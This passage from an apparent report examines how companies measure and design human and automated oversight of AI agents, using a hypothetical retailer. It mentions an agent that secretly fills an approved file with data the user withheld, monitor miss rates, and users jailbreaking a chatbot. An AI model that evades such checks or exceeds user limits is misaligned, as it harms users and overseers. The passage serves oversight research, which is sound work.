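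Hossain and colleagues measured how much better information helps reviewers. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled it with the raw invoice data the user wanted to withhold. Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different version of the approval screen.

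| What the reviewer saw | Violations caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

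Most of the gain came from showing reviewers the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two versions of the screen could have been due to chance. Reviewers with the best screen took twice as long as those with the plainest and refused more harmless actions. If the retailer's staff wrongly refused 14% of harmless actions, that would be about 70 a day.

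Giving reviewers more material doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's work that listed each requirement of the task, marked whether the agent had met it and linked it to the evidence. Twelve people used both the old and new displays, and half of the outputs they judged were wrong. Their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, with 35 correct judgments out of 48 using the old display and 37 out of 48 using the new one. But when they wrongly accepted an output, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the rows of green check marks contributed to the higher confidence.

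In the study of 457 clinicians, explanations in the form of highlighted images also did not significantly protect them from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows as an AI system's output becomes harder to check independently. This would explain why Hossain and colleagues' log helped and the check marks did not. The log let reviewers compare the action with the user's own instruction, while a check mark only repeated the agent's assessment of its own work. For the retailer, the photo and the account number from the order record would be more useful than the agent's written justification for the refund.

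*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A supervisor would look at the photo and the order, choose between refund, replacement and refusal, and only then see what the agent proposed. This should weaken automation bias, but it would take more time, and the paper doesn't measure how many more harmful actions reviewers would catch.

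### Planted test cases

A company can test its own reviewers by planting harmful requests in the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. Reid and colleagues recommend using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of past near misses. When the right answer to a past case is uncertain, they suggest giving someone plenty of time to work it out, then comparing that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

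*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If the machine is wrong 3% of the time and a reviewer has never overruled it, that person isn't really reviewing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of an agent's activity, including activity that people don't normally see, and counting those that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This would also reveal harmful actions that never reach the queue.

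The retailer could test its reviewers by planting five harmful requests a day. The requests would have to look like ordinary refunds and address changes, and the retailer's software would have to cancel any that a reviewer approved. The share of harmful items in the queue would rise only from 3.5% to 4.4%, so the test would hardly change the conditions reviewers work under. After 20 days, the retailer would have planted 100 requests. If reviewers had caught 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 71% to 87%, which would rule out a rate near 13.6%. The result would apply only to the kinds of harm the retailer had planted.

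Planted cases are a well-established way to measure reviewers' performance, but their effect on reviewers' attention is much less certain. The closest evidence is from Li and colleagues, who used their simulated attacks as training. Over 90% of the participants who perceived the risk said they had become more cautious, but this describes their intentions, not how many attacks they caught. Staff who know that some requests are tests may also become too cautious and refuse good refunds, so the retailer should also plant unusual but legitimate requests and count how many its staff refuse.

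## Do edits and review records measure quality?

Unlike planted requests, ordinary edits and refusals have no known answers to check them against. A retailer that treats a prompt as weak because staff heavily edit its drafts assumes that they change everything that is wrong and nothing else. But staff also rewrite sound drafts and send faulty ones unchanged, and they never see most of the agent's actions.

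### Edits to sound drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. They used it for 7,545 notes. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the physician who edited least changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words, and the one who edited most changed 69.3%. Judging by edits alone would therefore give very different ratings of the same software, depending on which physician used it.

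The physicians also rated 356 drafts for four kinds of error: material included by mistake, omissions, invented content and bias. A draft with no concerns scored 4. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family doctors, yet all 26 drafts they rated scored 4. The family doctors gave scores as low as 1.8. But only three of the specialists took part, and their editing figure comes from 21 notes, which may not be the ones they rated. The scale also did not cover style or structure, so a draft could score 4 and still need rearranging.

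Figures for the whole pilot show the same pattern. Physicians reported a concern in 32% of the drafts they rated but edited 85% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied individual figures. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes without reporting a concern.

Personal taste is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit what clinicians actually change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, while only 7.2% involved language style. (One passage could count under several headings.)

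Many of these changes made the note more precise without contradicting the draft. "Epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy", and "cramping" became "cramping at night". Others look like corrections, such as replacing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the edit was right, so their counts show where clinicians edited the draft but not how often the AI was wrong.

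The same group then interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen said they edit notes to correct facts. More said they edit to add the detail their specialty expects (25), meet billing and legal requirements (25), or make the note shorter and more professional (26). One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case the disease appears later. A neurosurgeon adds how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has had, because insurers want to know before they approve an operation. Most of the 30 used the tool frequently, and the counts show how many clinicians gave each reason, not how many edits it explains.

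Edits like the neurosurgeon's are still useful for improving a prompt. If staff keep adding the same required sentence, the company can put that requirement in the instructions. But it would be a mistake to count each addition as an error by the agent.

One edit can also serve several purposes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study, gives the example of a patient who had caught norovirus and needed to send a stool sample. The AI's draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, named the test, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Edit distance combines the sympathy and the changed medical advice into one number, and the sympathy accounts for more of it.

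### Heavy and light editors

Differences in how much reviewers edit can make a good prompt look weak. For example, a retailer has one prompt for late parcels and another for damaged goods, and one of its two reviewers rewrites far more than the other. Each prompt has 200 reviewed replies, but the reviewer who rewrites more handled most of the late-parcel replies.

| Share of replies edited | Late parcels | Damaged goods |
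| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy editor | 72 of 160 (45%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Light editor | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| Total | 76 of 200 (38%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |
| Average of the two editors' rates | 27.5% | 35% |

The totals make the late-parcel prompt look much worse. The gap of 15 percentage points is more than three standard errors, so shrinkage and strict cutoffs would not remove it. Yet each reviewer edited a smaller share of the late-parcel replies than of the damaged-goods replies. The order reverses in the bottom row, which weights the reviewers equally, as if each had handled half of the replies. This reversed gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the retailer can't yet conclude that the damaged-goods prompt is weaker, but it has no reason to start by rewriting the late-parcel one.

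A change of editors can also look like improvement over time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial in which staff used 17.5% of the AI's drafts at first and 35.8% at follow-up. By then, 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians, so some of the rise may reflect who was using the tool. In the same trial, a revised prompt earned fewer thumbs-down ratings but did not change how often staff used the drafts, so a company tracking only one of these measures could have misjudged the revision's effect.

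Comparing two prompts within each reviewer's edits works only if the same reviewers handle replies from both. If one reviewer handles every late-parcel reply, nobody can separate the prompt's effect from the reviewer's. Assigning replies to reviewers at random solves this if the log records who made each edit.

The comparison also can't show which reviewer is right. The one who edits more may be fussy, or may be the only one who checks the dates. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that even fraud investigators can disagree about the same case. The retailer could give both reviewers the same 50 drafts and check the differences against its order records.

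### Faulty drafts that people send

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would correct faulty drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies had significant errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
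- a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI-drafted replies. Only one physician fixed all four, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the AI drafts were trustworthy.

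Physicians edited about 60% of the faulty drafts but fixed the error in only a third of all the faulty drafts. In roughly a quarter, they changed something else and sent the error to the patient, but an edit log would show those drafts as corrected.

The study was small and used fictional patients, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. But the result is consistent with other evidence on automation bias, and busy staff answering real messages might not do better.

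Review removes many errors in some settings. The review article *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The article also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice something absent. Omissions were the most common error in the UC Davis pilot, affecting 18% of the rated drafts. Edit records therefore probably undercount omissions, one of the most frequent faults in AI drafts.

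### From edit rate to fault rate

A short formula shows when an edit rate is informative. Let q be the share of a prompt's drafts that contain a fault, d the share of faulty drafts that staff edit, and s the share of sound drafts that they edit. Then

edit rate = q·d + (1 − q)·s

If staff edit 60% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones, a rise in the fault rate from 10% to 20% raises the edit rate from 15% to 20%. If they still edit 60% of faulty drafts but also edit 40% of sound ones, the same rise in faults raises the edit rate only from 42% to 44%. Detecting the change at three standard errors takes about 460 outputs in the first case and about 5,500 in the second. If staff edit sound and faulty drafts equally often, the edit rate contains no information about quality.

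An edit rate can also fall because staff are paying less attention. With a fault rate of 20%, a drop in d from 60% to 30% lowers the edit rate from 20% to 14%, even though the drafts are no better. The UC Davis researchers recommend tracking both the share of notes left unedited and the share heavily edited, because a change in either could mean that physicians are reviewing differently.

A company that knows d and s can work backwards to the fault rate:

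q = (edit rate − s)/(d − s)

Estimating d and s requires checking a random sample of drafts, including ones that staff didn't edit, against reliable records. The company has to repeat this check from time to time, and separately for different groups of staff, because both numbers depend on who is editing.

### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Companies can also learn from what users write back to an agent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of chatbot conversations. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages late in longer conversations, and most of it was negative.

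The little praise in the data was a poor guide to quality. In one collection, much of the praise came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and thanked it when it complied. The retailer has a similar problem if a customer thanks the agent for a refund they weren't entitled to.

Even finding the feedback is difficult. When Liu and colleagues had a language model search complete conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked contained none. A company that counts complaints this way could see the number change because it switched language models.

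They then tested whether complaints could improve two small models. A stronger model rewrote answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and the small models trained on the rewrites. The results for one small model, Vicuna, using conversations from the WildChat collection were as follows.

| Training data | Score on short questions | Score on longer, harder questions |
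| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites of random answers | 6.19 | 28.74 |
| Rewrites of criticised answers, from scratch | 6.38 | 27.97 |
| Rewrites of criticised answers, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.38 |

Using the complaints helped with short questions and hurt with harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already contained clear instructions, and that training a model to guess what users wanted but hadn't said made it follow those instructions less closely. Support staff know the company's policies and are accountable for what they send, so their edits should be more reliable than strangers' complaints. But even a fair complaint about one answer can be a bad guide to others.

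### Outcomes that refusals hide

When a supervisor refuses a refund, the retailer seldom learns whether the refund would have been harmless. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release people at random, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for detained ones.

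In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem while advising a small-loans company. When a model would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved, repayment records showed whether it was right. When it would have approved a loan that the officers refused, there was no repayment to check.

The retailer would face the same gap if it wanted to replace its staff with an automated reviewer. Staff refuse about 24 requests a day. Suppose the new reviewer would have allowed ten of those. The review records can't show whether staff were right to refuse them. If all ten were good refunds, the change would do no harm and please ten customers, but if all ten were harmful, it would cost $10,000 a day.

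According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, such as reweighting, often fail here too, even when the records include everything the experts knew. For example, if supervisors refuse every refund to a foreign card, the retailer has no approved refund of that kind to give extra weight to.

Differences between reviewers can fill part of the gap. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction. Suppose two supervisors each receive 1,000 randomly assigned refund requests, and one approves 950 and the other 850. The retailer removes the 100 that the model rates as riskiest from the lenient supervisor's 950 approvals, then compares the harm in the remaining 850 with the harm in the strict supervisor's 850. Both groups have known outcomes because a supervisor approved every refund in them.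 The method still can't test the model on the 50 requests that the lenient supervisor refused.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the same idea. If requests are assigned to reviewers almost at random, a request that one reviewer refuses might have gone to another who would have approved it, and its outcome would have been recorded. This is a second reason to assign requests at random, in addition to distinguishing weak prompts from reviewers who edit heavily.

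A randomised trial can also measure whether a change helps the staff themselves. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which works by subtraction. Suppose the retailer tests a new approval screen on half of 2,000 requests:

| | Old screen | New screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 950 | 940 |
| Approved and later found harmful | 9 | 5 |

Random assignment should put about the same number of harmful requests in each group. If staff with the new screen approved four fewer harmful requests, they must have refused about four more of them. They refused ten more requests in total, so about six of the extra refusals were of harmless requests. The retailer can therefore weigh four prevented harms against six wrongly refused customers without learning the outcome of any refused request. Differences this small could be due to chance, so a real trial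 would need many more requests.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long known of a related error. Patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive examination, so a study that counts only examined patients will get the test's accuracy wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* calls this partial verification bias.

The retailer would make this mistake if it calculated its flags' catch rate only from the actions it had checked. In 100 days, its agent takes a million actions. The flags mark 51,700 of these, including 1,800 harmful ones. The other 948,300 include 200 harmful actions. Suppose auditors check every flagged action and a random 1% of the unflagged ones, and judge them all correctly. On average, they will find two of the 200 harmful actions that weren't flagged.

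| Measure | Counting checked actions only | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate of the flags | 99.9% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 84% | 5% |
| Share of flagged actions that are harmful | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The unweighted figures wrongly make the flags look almost perfect at finding harm and very poor at sparing harmless actions, because they leave out 99% of the unflagged actions. An early correction by Begg and Greenes uses the same kind of weighting as the estimate of a prompt's true edit rate above. Here, each audited unflagged action counts 100 times.

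The last row needs no correction because it covers only flagged actions, and the auditors checked all of them. In medicine, such figures stay accurate if doctors choose whom to examine by the test result alone, but not if they also use other information about the patient. The retailer would have the same problem if it added unflagged actions that customers had complained about to its random sample. Those actions are far more likely to be harmful, so each one should count only once.

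Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The corrected catch rate of 90% depends on two harmful actions among the 9,483 that the auditors picked at random. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99%.

### Flagging models that learn from their own flags

Missing outcomes do more damage when a company uses its review records to retrain the model that sets the flags. If the model gives address changes low scores, staff will review few of them and record little harm. The next version learns from those records that address changes are safe and flags even fewer.

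*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that this kind of loop can occur when software decides where to send police and then learns from the crimes they discover there. The software can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, unless the designers also change how the software uses the crimes that officers discover. Complaints would help the retailer in the same limited way. A customer will complain about a missing refund but may never find out that the agent sent their address to a stranger.

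Insurers face the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compared two policies in simulations. Always investigating the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud could leave the model with wrong estimates, however much data the insurer collected. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, appeared to lead to the right estimates, though the paper does not prove that it always does. It does prove that the insurer can update its model with the usual formula, as if it had picked claims purely at random, as long as the choice depends only on past observations.

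Proportional selection can still be slow to find a blind spot. Suppose the retailer chooses its 500 daily reviews this way, and its model gives 1,000 address changes a score of 0.01% each when the average for all actions is 0.2%. Staff would review two or three of these changes a day. If one in 1,000 is harmful, they would take an average of 400 days to find one. Giving every action at least a 3% chance of review would cut that to about a month, but would use 300 of the 500 reviews.

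Staff can also search for harm themselves. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that investigators' own searches can complement a model's suggestions, but that each person's searches introduce a different bias. An investigator who has just dealt with a stolen card will probably look for more stolen cards. Searches are therefore useful for finding new kinds of harm but not for estimating how common harm is.

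### What a random audit can show

The retailer leaves 9,483 actions unflagged each day. An auditor who carefully checks a random 300 of them and finds nothing harmful still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a harm rate of about 1%, or 94 harmful actions a day. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of finding no harm in 300 actions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%.

The true number in this example is two harmful actions a day, and an audit of 300 actions would find one only about 6% of the time. A clean result was therefore likely. It rules out a disaster, such as 500 harmful actions a day, but it can't show that the flags are working well. If the auditors miss 20% of the harmful actions they review, the upper limit rises to about 118 a day.

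The retailer can learn more from the same 300 audits by auditing riskier actions at a higher rate. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged actions are refunds and address changes, and the other 7,483 are replies and cancellations. The retailer could audit 200 actions chosen at random from the first group and 100 from the second. When it estimates total harm, it would count each audited action in the first group as 10 actions and each one in the second as about 75.

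If all 300 were harmless, the retailer could be fairly confident that it had no more than about 30 harmful refunds and address changes a day. The limit for replies and cancellations would be much looser, at about 220. This is a sensible use of audits if a bad refund costs more than a bad reply. But a single harmful reply found in the audit would add 75 to the estimated daily total, so the estimate could jump from week to week.

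Combining audits from many weeks gives tighter limits. The table assumes 300 audits a week, chosen at random from all unflagged actions, and a harm rate that doesn't change.

| Period | Actions audited | Harmful actions found | Upper limit on the harm rate | Upper limit per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 94 |
| 10 weeks | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 9 |
| 10 weeks | 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 15 |
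| 30 weeks | 9,000 | 2 | 0.07% | 7 |

If the agent has become more dangerous since the early audits, these upper limits on risk are too low. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies this problem for banks that want software to approve or block payments without a person. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's risk unless the bank assumes a maximum rate at which the risk can change. Deng's method raises the upper limit by the fastest assumed rate of increase multiplied by the average age of the audits.

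Suppose the harm rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a week. Ten weeks of audits are about five weeks old on average, so the retailer adds 0.05 points to their upper limit. If those audits found no harmful actions, the limit becomes 0.15%, or about 14 harmful actions a day. Thirty weeks of audits are about 15 weeks old on average, so the retailer adds 0.15 points. If those audits found two harmful actions, the limit rises from 0.07% to 0.22%, or about 21 a day. The longer record now gives the higher limit because its audits are older on average.

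Deng requires the company to set this allowance before it sees the audit results. If the allowance is too large, the company will keep reviewing actions that software could safely handle, and if it is too small, the company may trust the software too much. An allowance for gradual change doesn't cover sudden change, so the retailer should start a new audit record whenever it changes the agent's model or the rules for flagging its actions.

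## When is human review worth its cost?

A check is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs to run. The retailer can test this by adding the daily cost of reviews to the expected loss from harmful actions that still get through, then comparing the totals with and without the check.

### Four arrangements for one retailer

Without review, the 20 harmful actions cost the retailer $20,000 a day. If reviewers who catch 80% of harmful actions check all 10,000 actions, the retailer spends $20,000 on reviews and still loses $4,000. If they check only the 517 flagged actions, reviews cost $1,034 and an average of 5.6 harmful actions get through: two that weren't flagged and 3.6 that reviewers miss. Reviews and losses then total about $6,600, ignoring the small backlog.

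An automated reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions lets 3.4 through. If it also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and each wrong block costs $5, the total cost is about $3,600. The $5 figure assumes that the agent usually finds another way to help the customer. If each wrong block instead cost $20, the figure used earlier for a wrong refusal, the total would be about $4,200.

| Cost per day | People catch 80%, harm costs $1,000 | People catch 13.6%, harm costs $1,000 | People catch 80%, harm costs $100,000 |
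| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| People approve everything | $24,000 | $37,300 | $420,000 |
| People review flagged actions | $6,600 | $18,600 | $561,000 |
| Automated reviewer | $3,600 | $3,600 | $340,000 |

At a human catch rate of 13.6%, the order stays the same, but reviewing flagged actions loses most of its benefit. Staff review would cost $1,034 and prevent about $2,400 of harm.

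If each harmful action costs $100,000, the ranking changes. Having a person approve every action moves from last place to second, ahead of reviewing only flagged actions, because the extra reviews cost about $19,000 and prevent $160,000 of harm from actions that the flags missed. The two arrangements cost the same when a harmful action costs about $11,900, or about $70,000 if people catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions they review.

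The automated reviewer comes first in every column, but that result relies on rates from tests of coding agents, which are only illustrative here because nobody has measured them on refunds. With auto mode's rates from the stress test by Ji and colleagues (81.0% missed, 19.8% wrongly blocked), an automated reviewer would cost the retailer about $26,100 a day, more than having no check. To beat staff who catch 80% of flagged harm, an automated reviewer has to miss less than about 32%.

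The retailer could also use both, which saves money only if people catch enough of the harm that the automated reviewer misses. Suppose the flags still mark 90% of the harmful actions that the automated reviewer allows, and people check the 500 or so flagged actions among those it allowed, at an added cost of $1,000 a day. If people catch 80% of the harmful ones, the total falls from $3,600 to about $2,150. If they catch only 5%, which is how often Anthropic's testers refused commands that auto mode had allowed, the total rises to about $4,400.

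### What oversight costs companies

Human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer service agent in banking, and tokens another 20 to 25%, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, bases these figures on its own analysis and doesn't explain its method. If they are roughly right, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by about 36%, compared with about 11% for halving the price of tokens. McKinsey therefore advises companies to reduce the number of cases that need a person and to make each review simpler.

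The retailer's $2 per review may be low for expert work. In McKinsey's example of an agent that signs up new bank customers, going from 2,500 to 5,000 customers a year adds about $5,000 in costs, or $2 per additional customer. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of such cases. If oversight makes up the same share of the cost as in customer service, each review costs roughly $7 to $15. At $10 a review, checking the retailer's flagged actions would cost a total of $10,800 a day, compared with $104,000 for approving everything.

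### Time spent checking drafts

Reviewing a draft takes time even when the draft is good, because someone has to read it. Seegmiller and colleagues used 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians to study how much editing AI drafts would need. They used about 144,000 of these for training and ran tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. They had a language model estimate how much a clinician would have to add or delete to turn each draft into the reply a clinician had written.

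The best models would reduce editing by 25 to 26%. In a comparison of three experts' replies to 40 messages, using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would reduce it by only 24%. Much of the remaining editing therefore comes from differences between clinicians, and a better general-purpose model might not remove it.

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the research, warns that physicians may spend longer editing a drafted reply than writing their own, but the study did not measure time and leaves that to future work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when people edit less than 30% of the content. Burdick suggests that at 75%, starting from scratch may be quicker.

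A Dutch hospital timed its staff as they answered patient messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians answered in 2024, choosing each time whether to start from the AI's draft or a blank page.

| Median seconds | Blank page | Draft, at least 10% kept | Draft, less than 10% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
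| Writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

Useful drafts saved writing time, but reading them took nearly as much time as they saved. Clinicians discarded almost all of the text in 302 of the 529 drafts they opened. Because clinicians chose when to use a draft, the messages in the three columns may differ in difficulty.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) reduced that problem by randomising when volunteers received the tool. Across 10,679 replies by 122 physicians, drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, with no clear change in writing time.

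Both studies used models that are now old. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026) cites a longer pilot in which drafts saved an average of 13 seconds per response. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. In another pilot, clinicians felt less burdened even though their logged time did not fall, so time alone may understate the benefit.

Slower reviews can be worth paying for. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best approval screen doubled the time per decision and raised the share of violations caught from 45% to 76%. If the retailer's staff improved as much on flagged actions, spending an extra $2 per review would prevent about $11 of harm and add about 30 cents in costs from wrong refusals. The retailer would also need twice as many staff hours for review.

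### Gains from fewer interruptions

Approval requests also delay whoever is waiting for an answer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. This is the company's figure for its own product, and the users may have adopted auto mode because they already produced more. The pull requests may also be smaller.

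OpenAI reports that Codex sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. It does not report how this affects the amount of work completed. The gain from fewer stops would probably be smaller for the retailer, since its agent can serve other customers while one refund waits.

### Stopping a whole prompt

Blocking actions one at a time is a poor response when a new prompt version is producing the same fault all day. An automatic intervention can act on the whole prompt or agent instead:

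- A pause stops the prompt, so its customers wait or go to staff.
- A return to the last good version keeps the service running with older wording.
- Reduced permissions let the agent keep working but limit the damage, for example by letting it draft refunds without issuing them.
- A higher review share sends more of the prompt's outputs to people while the rest run.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools, cancel staged actions or force it into manual mode. The same controls can run automatically, which matters at night or when the reviewers have a backlog.

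Returning to an earlier version of the prompt is often the cheapest response, but it works only if the new wording caused the fault. It would not help if the carrier's system had stopped supplying delivery dates. The old version may also contain an outdated returns policy, or may never have run on the current model, so the retailer should retest it from time to time. Going back also does not recover refunds already sent, which staff have to find in the log by prompt version.

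### Trigger rules

Suppose staff check a random 5% of one prompt's outputs, about 12 a day, and count serious faults in batches of 20 checked outputs. The third fault in a batch pauses the prompt. If staff catch 80% of the faults they see, each faulty output has a 4% chance of adding to the count. The prompt will therefore produce about 75 faulty outputs before it stops:

faulty outputs before a pause = faults required/(share checked × catch rate) = 3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75

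A very bad version reaches 75 faults in a day and a less bad one takes longer, but the total stays about the same as long as the faults are frequent enough to fall in one batch. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the total would be about 440 faults.

A sound prompt can also trigger the rule by chance. Suppose staff find a serious fault in 2% of its checked outputs, and a false pause sends a day's 250 requests to people at $2 per request, for a total cost of $500.

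| Faults required in a batch of 20 | False pauses across 40 prompts | Average cost of false pauses | Faulty outputs before a real fault triggers a pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 every 2 days | $750 a day | 50 |
| 3 | 1 every 6 days | $90 a day | 75 |
| 4 | 1 every 67 days | $7 a day | 100 |

Requiring four faults instead of three saves about $80 a day but lets through 25 more faulty outputs each time a prompt breaks. If each faulty output costs $1,000, the three-fault rule is better as long as at least one of the 40 prompts breaks every 300 days or so. If each costs $30, it is better only if at least one breaks every nine days or so. The retailer can set a more sensitive trigger for going back to the previous version than for a pause, because going back by mistake takes perhaps an hour of someone's time.

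Small declines do more damage before anyone notices. Detecting a rise in the edit rate from 20% to 30% takes about 144 reviewed outputs, as calculated earlier, and the prompt produces about 2,900 outputs while those reviews accumulate. If all the extra edits correct real faults, the decline adds about 290 faulty outputs.

Releasing a new version to a few customers first reduces the harm without more reviews. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this with software, by randomly assigning a small share of users to the new version and comparing them with users of the old one. The retailer could give a new prompt version 25 of the 250 daily requests and half of the 12 or so reviews, so staff would check a quarter of its outputs. If 30% of outputs were faulty, staff would find the third fault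 in two days instead of one, but after about 15 faulty outputs instead of 75.

The test used to compare versions should remain valid when the results are checked repeatedly. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers kept rerunning tests designed to be run once, hoping to find problems early. Each rerun adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated after each of ten equal batches of data, raises at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

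The sequential test keeps the overall false-alarm rate at its chosen level however often someone checks the results. It puts a margin of uncertainty around each version's results and stops the release when the margins no longer overlap. The margins have to be wider than those of a test that is run only once, so small problems take longer to confirm, but large ones still show up early. The test also compares the full range of results, because an average can hide a serious problem. The average delay before a video starts could stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer. Similarly, a prompt's average edit distance could stay the same while staff have to completely rewrite more of its replies.

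### Review rates that follow the record

Factories have long varied inspection with a supplier's record. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has inspectors check a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. Inspection starts at a normal level and changes as follows:

| Change | Condition |
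| --- | --- |
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five batches in a row |
| Tightened to a full stop | They reject five batches in total while inspection is tightened |
| Normal to reduced | They accept ten batches in a row, with few defects in the samples and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one batch, or production becomes irregular |

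Under these rules, suppliers lose trust faster than they earn it. If inspection stops completely, it can resume only after the supplier has fixed the cause, and it resumes at the tightened level.

Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* traces the current international standard back to the military one. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a level at which inspectors skip some batches. A supplier must now reach a running score of 30 to qualify for reduced inspection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. ISO also says to apply the rules separately to each producer and production process, so the retailer should start a new record for every new combination of prompt version and model.

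An agent's actions arrive one at a time, so a related scheme for continuous production fits them better. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are good, then check only a sample. They go back to checking every item if they find a defect, the product changes, or production stops for more than three working days.

Suppose the retailer requires 100 good outputs in a row and then checks 5%. A standard formula gives the average share that staff would check, assuming they find every fault:

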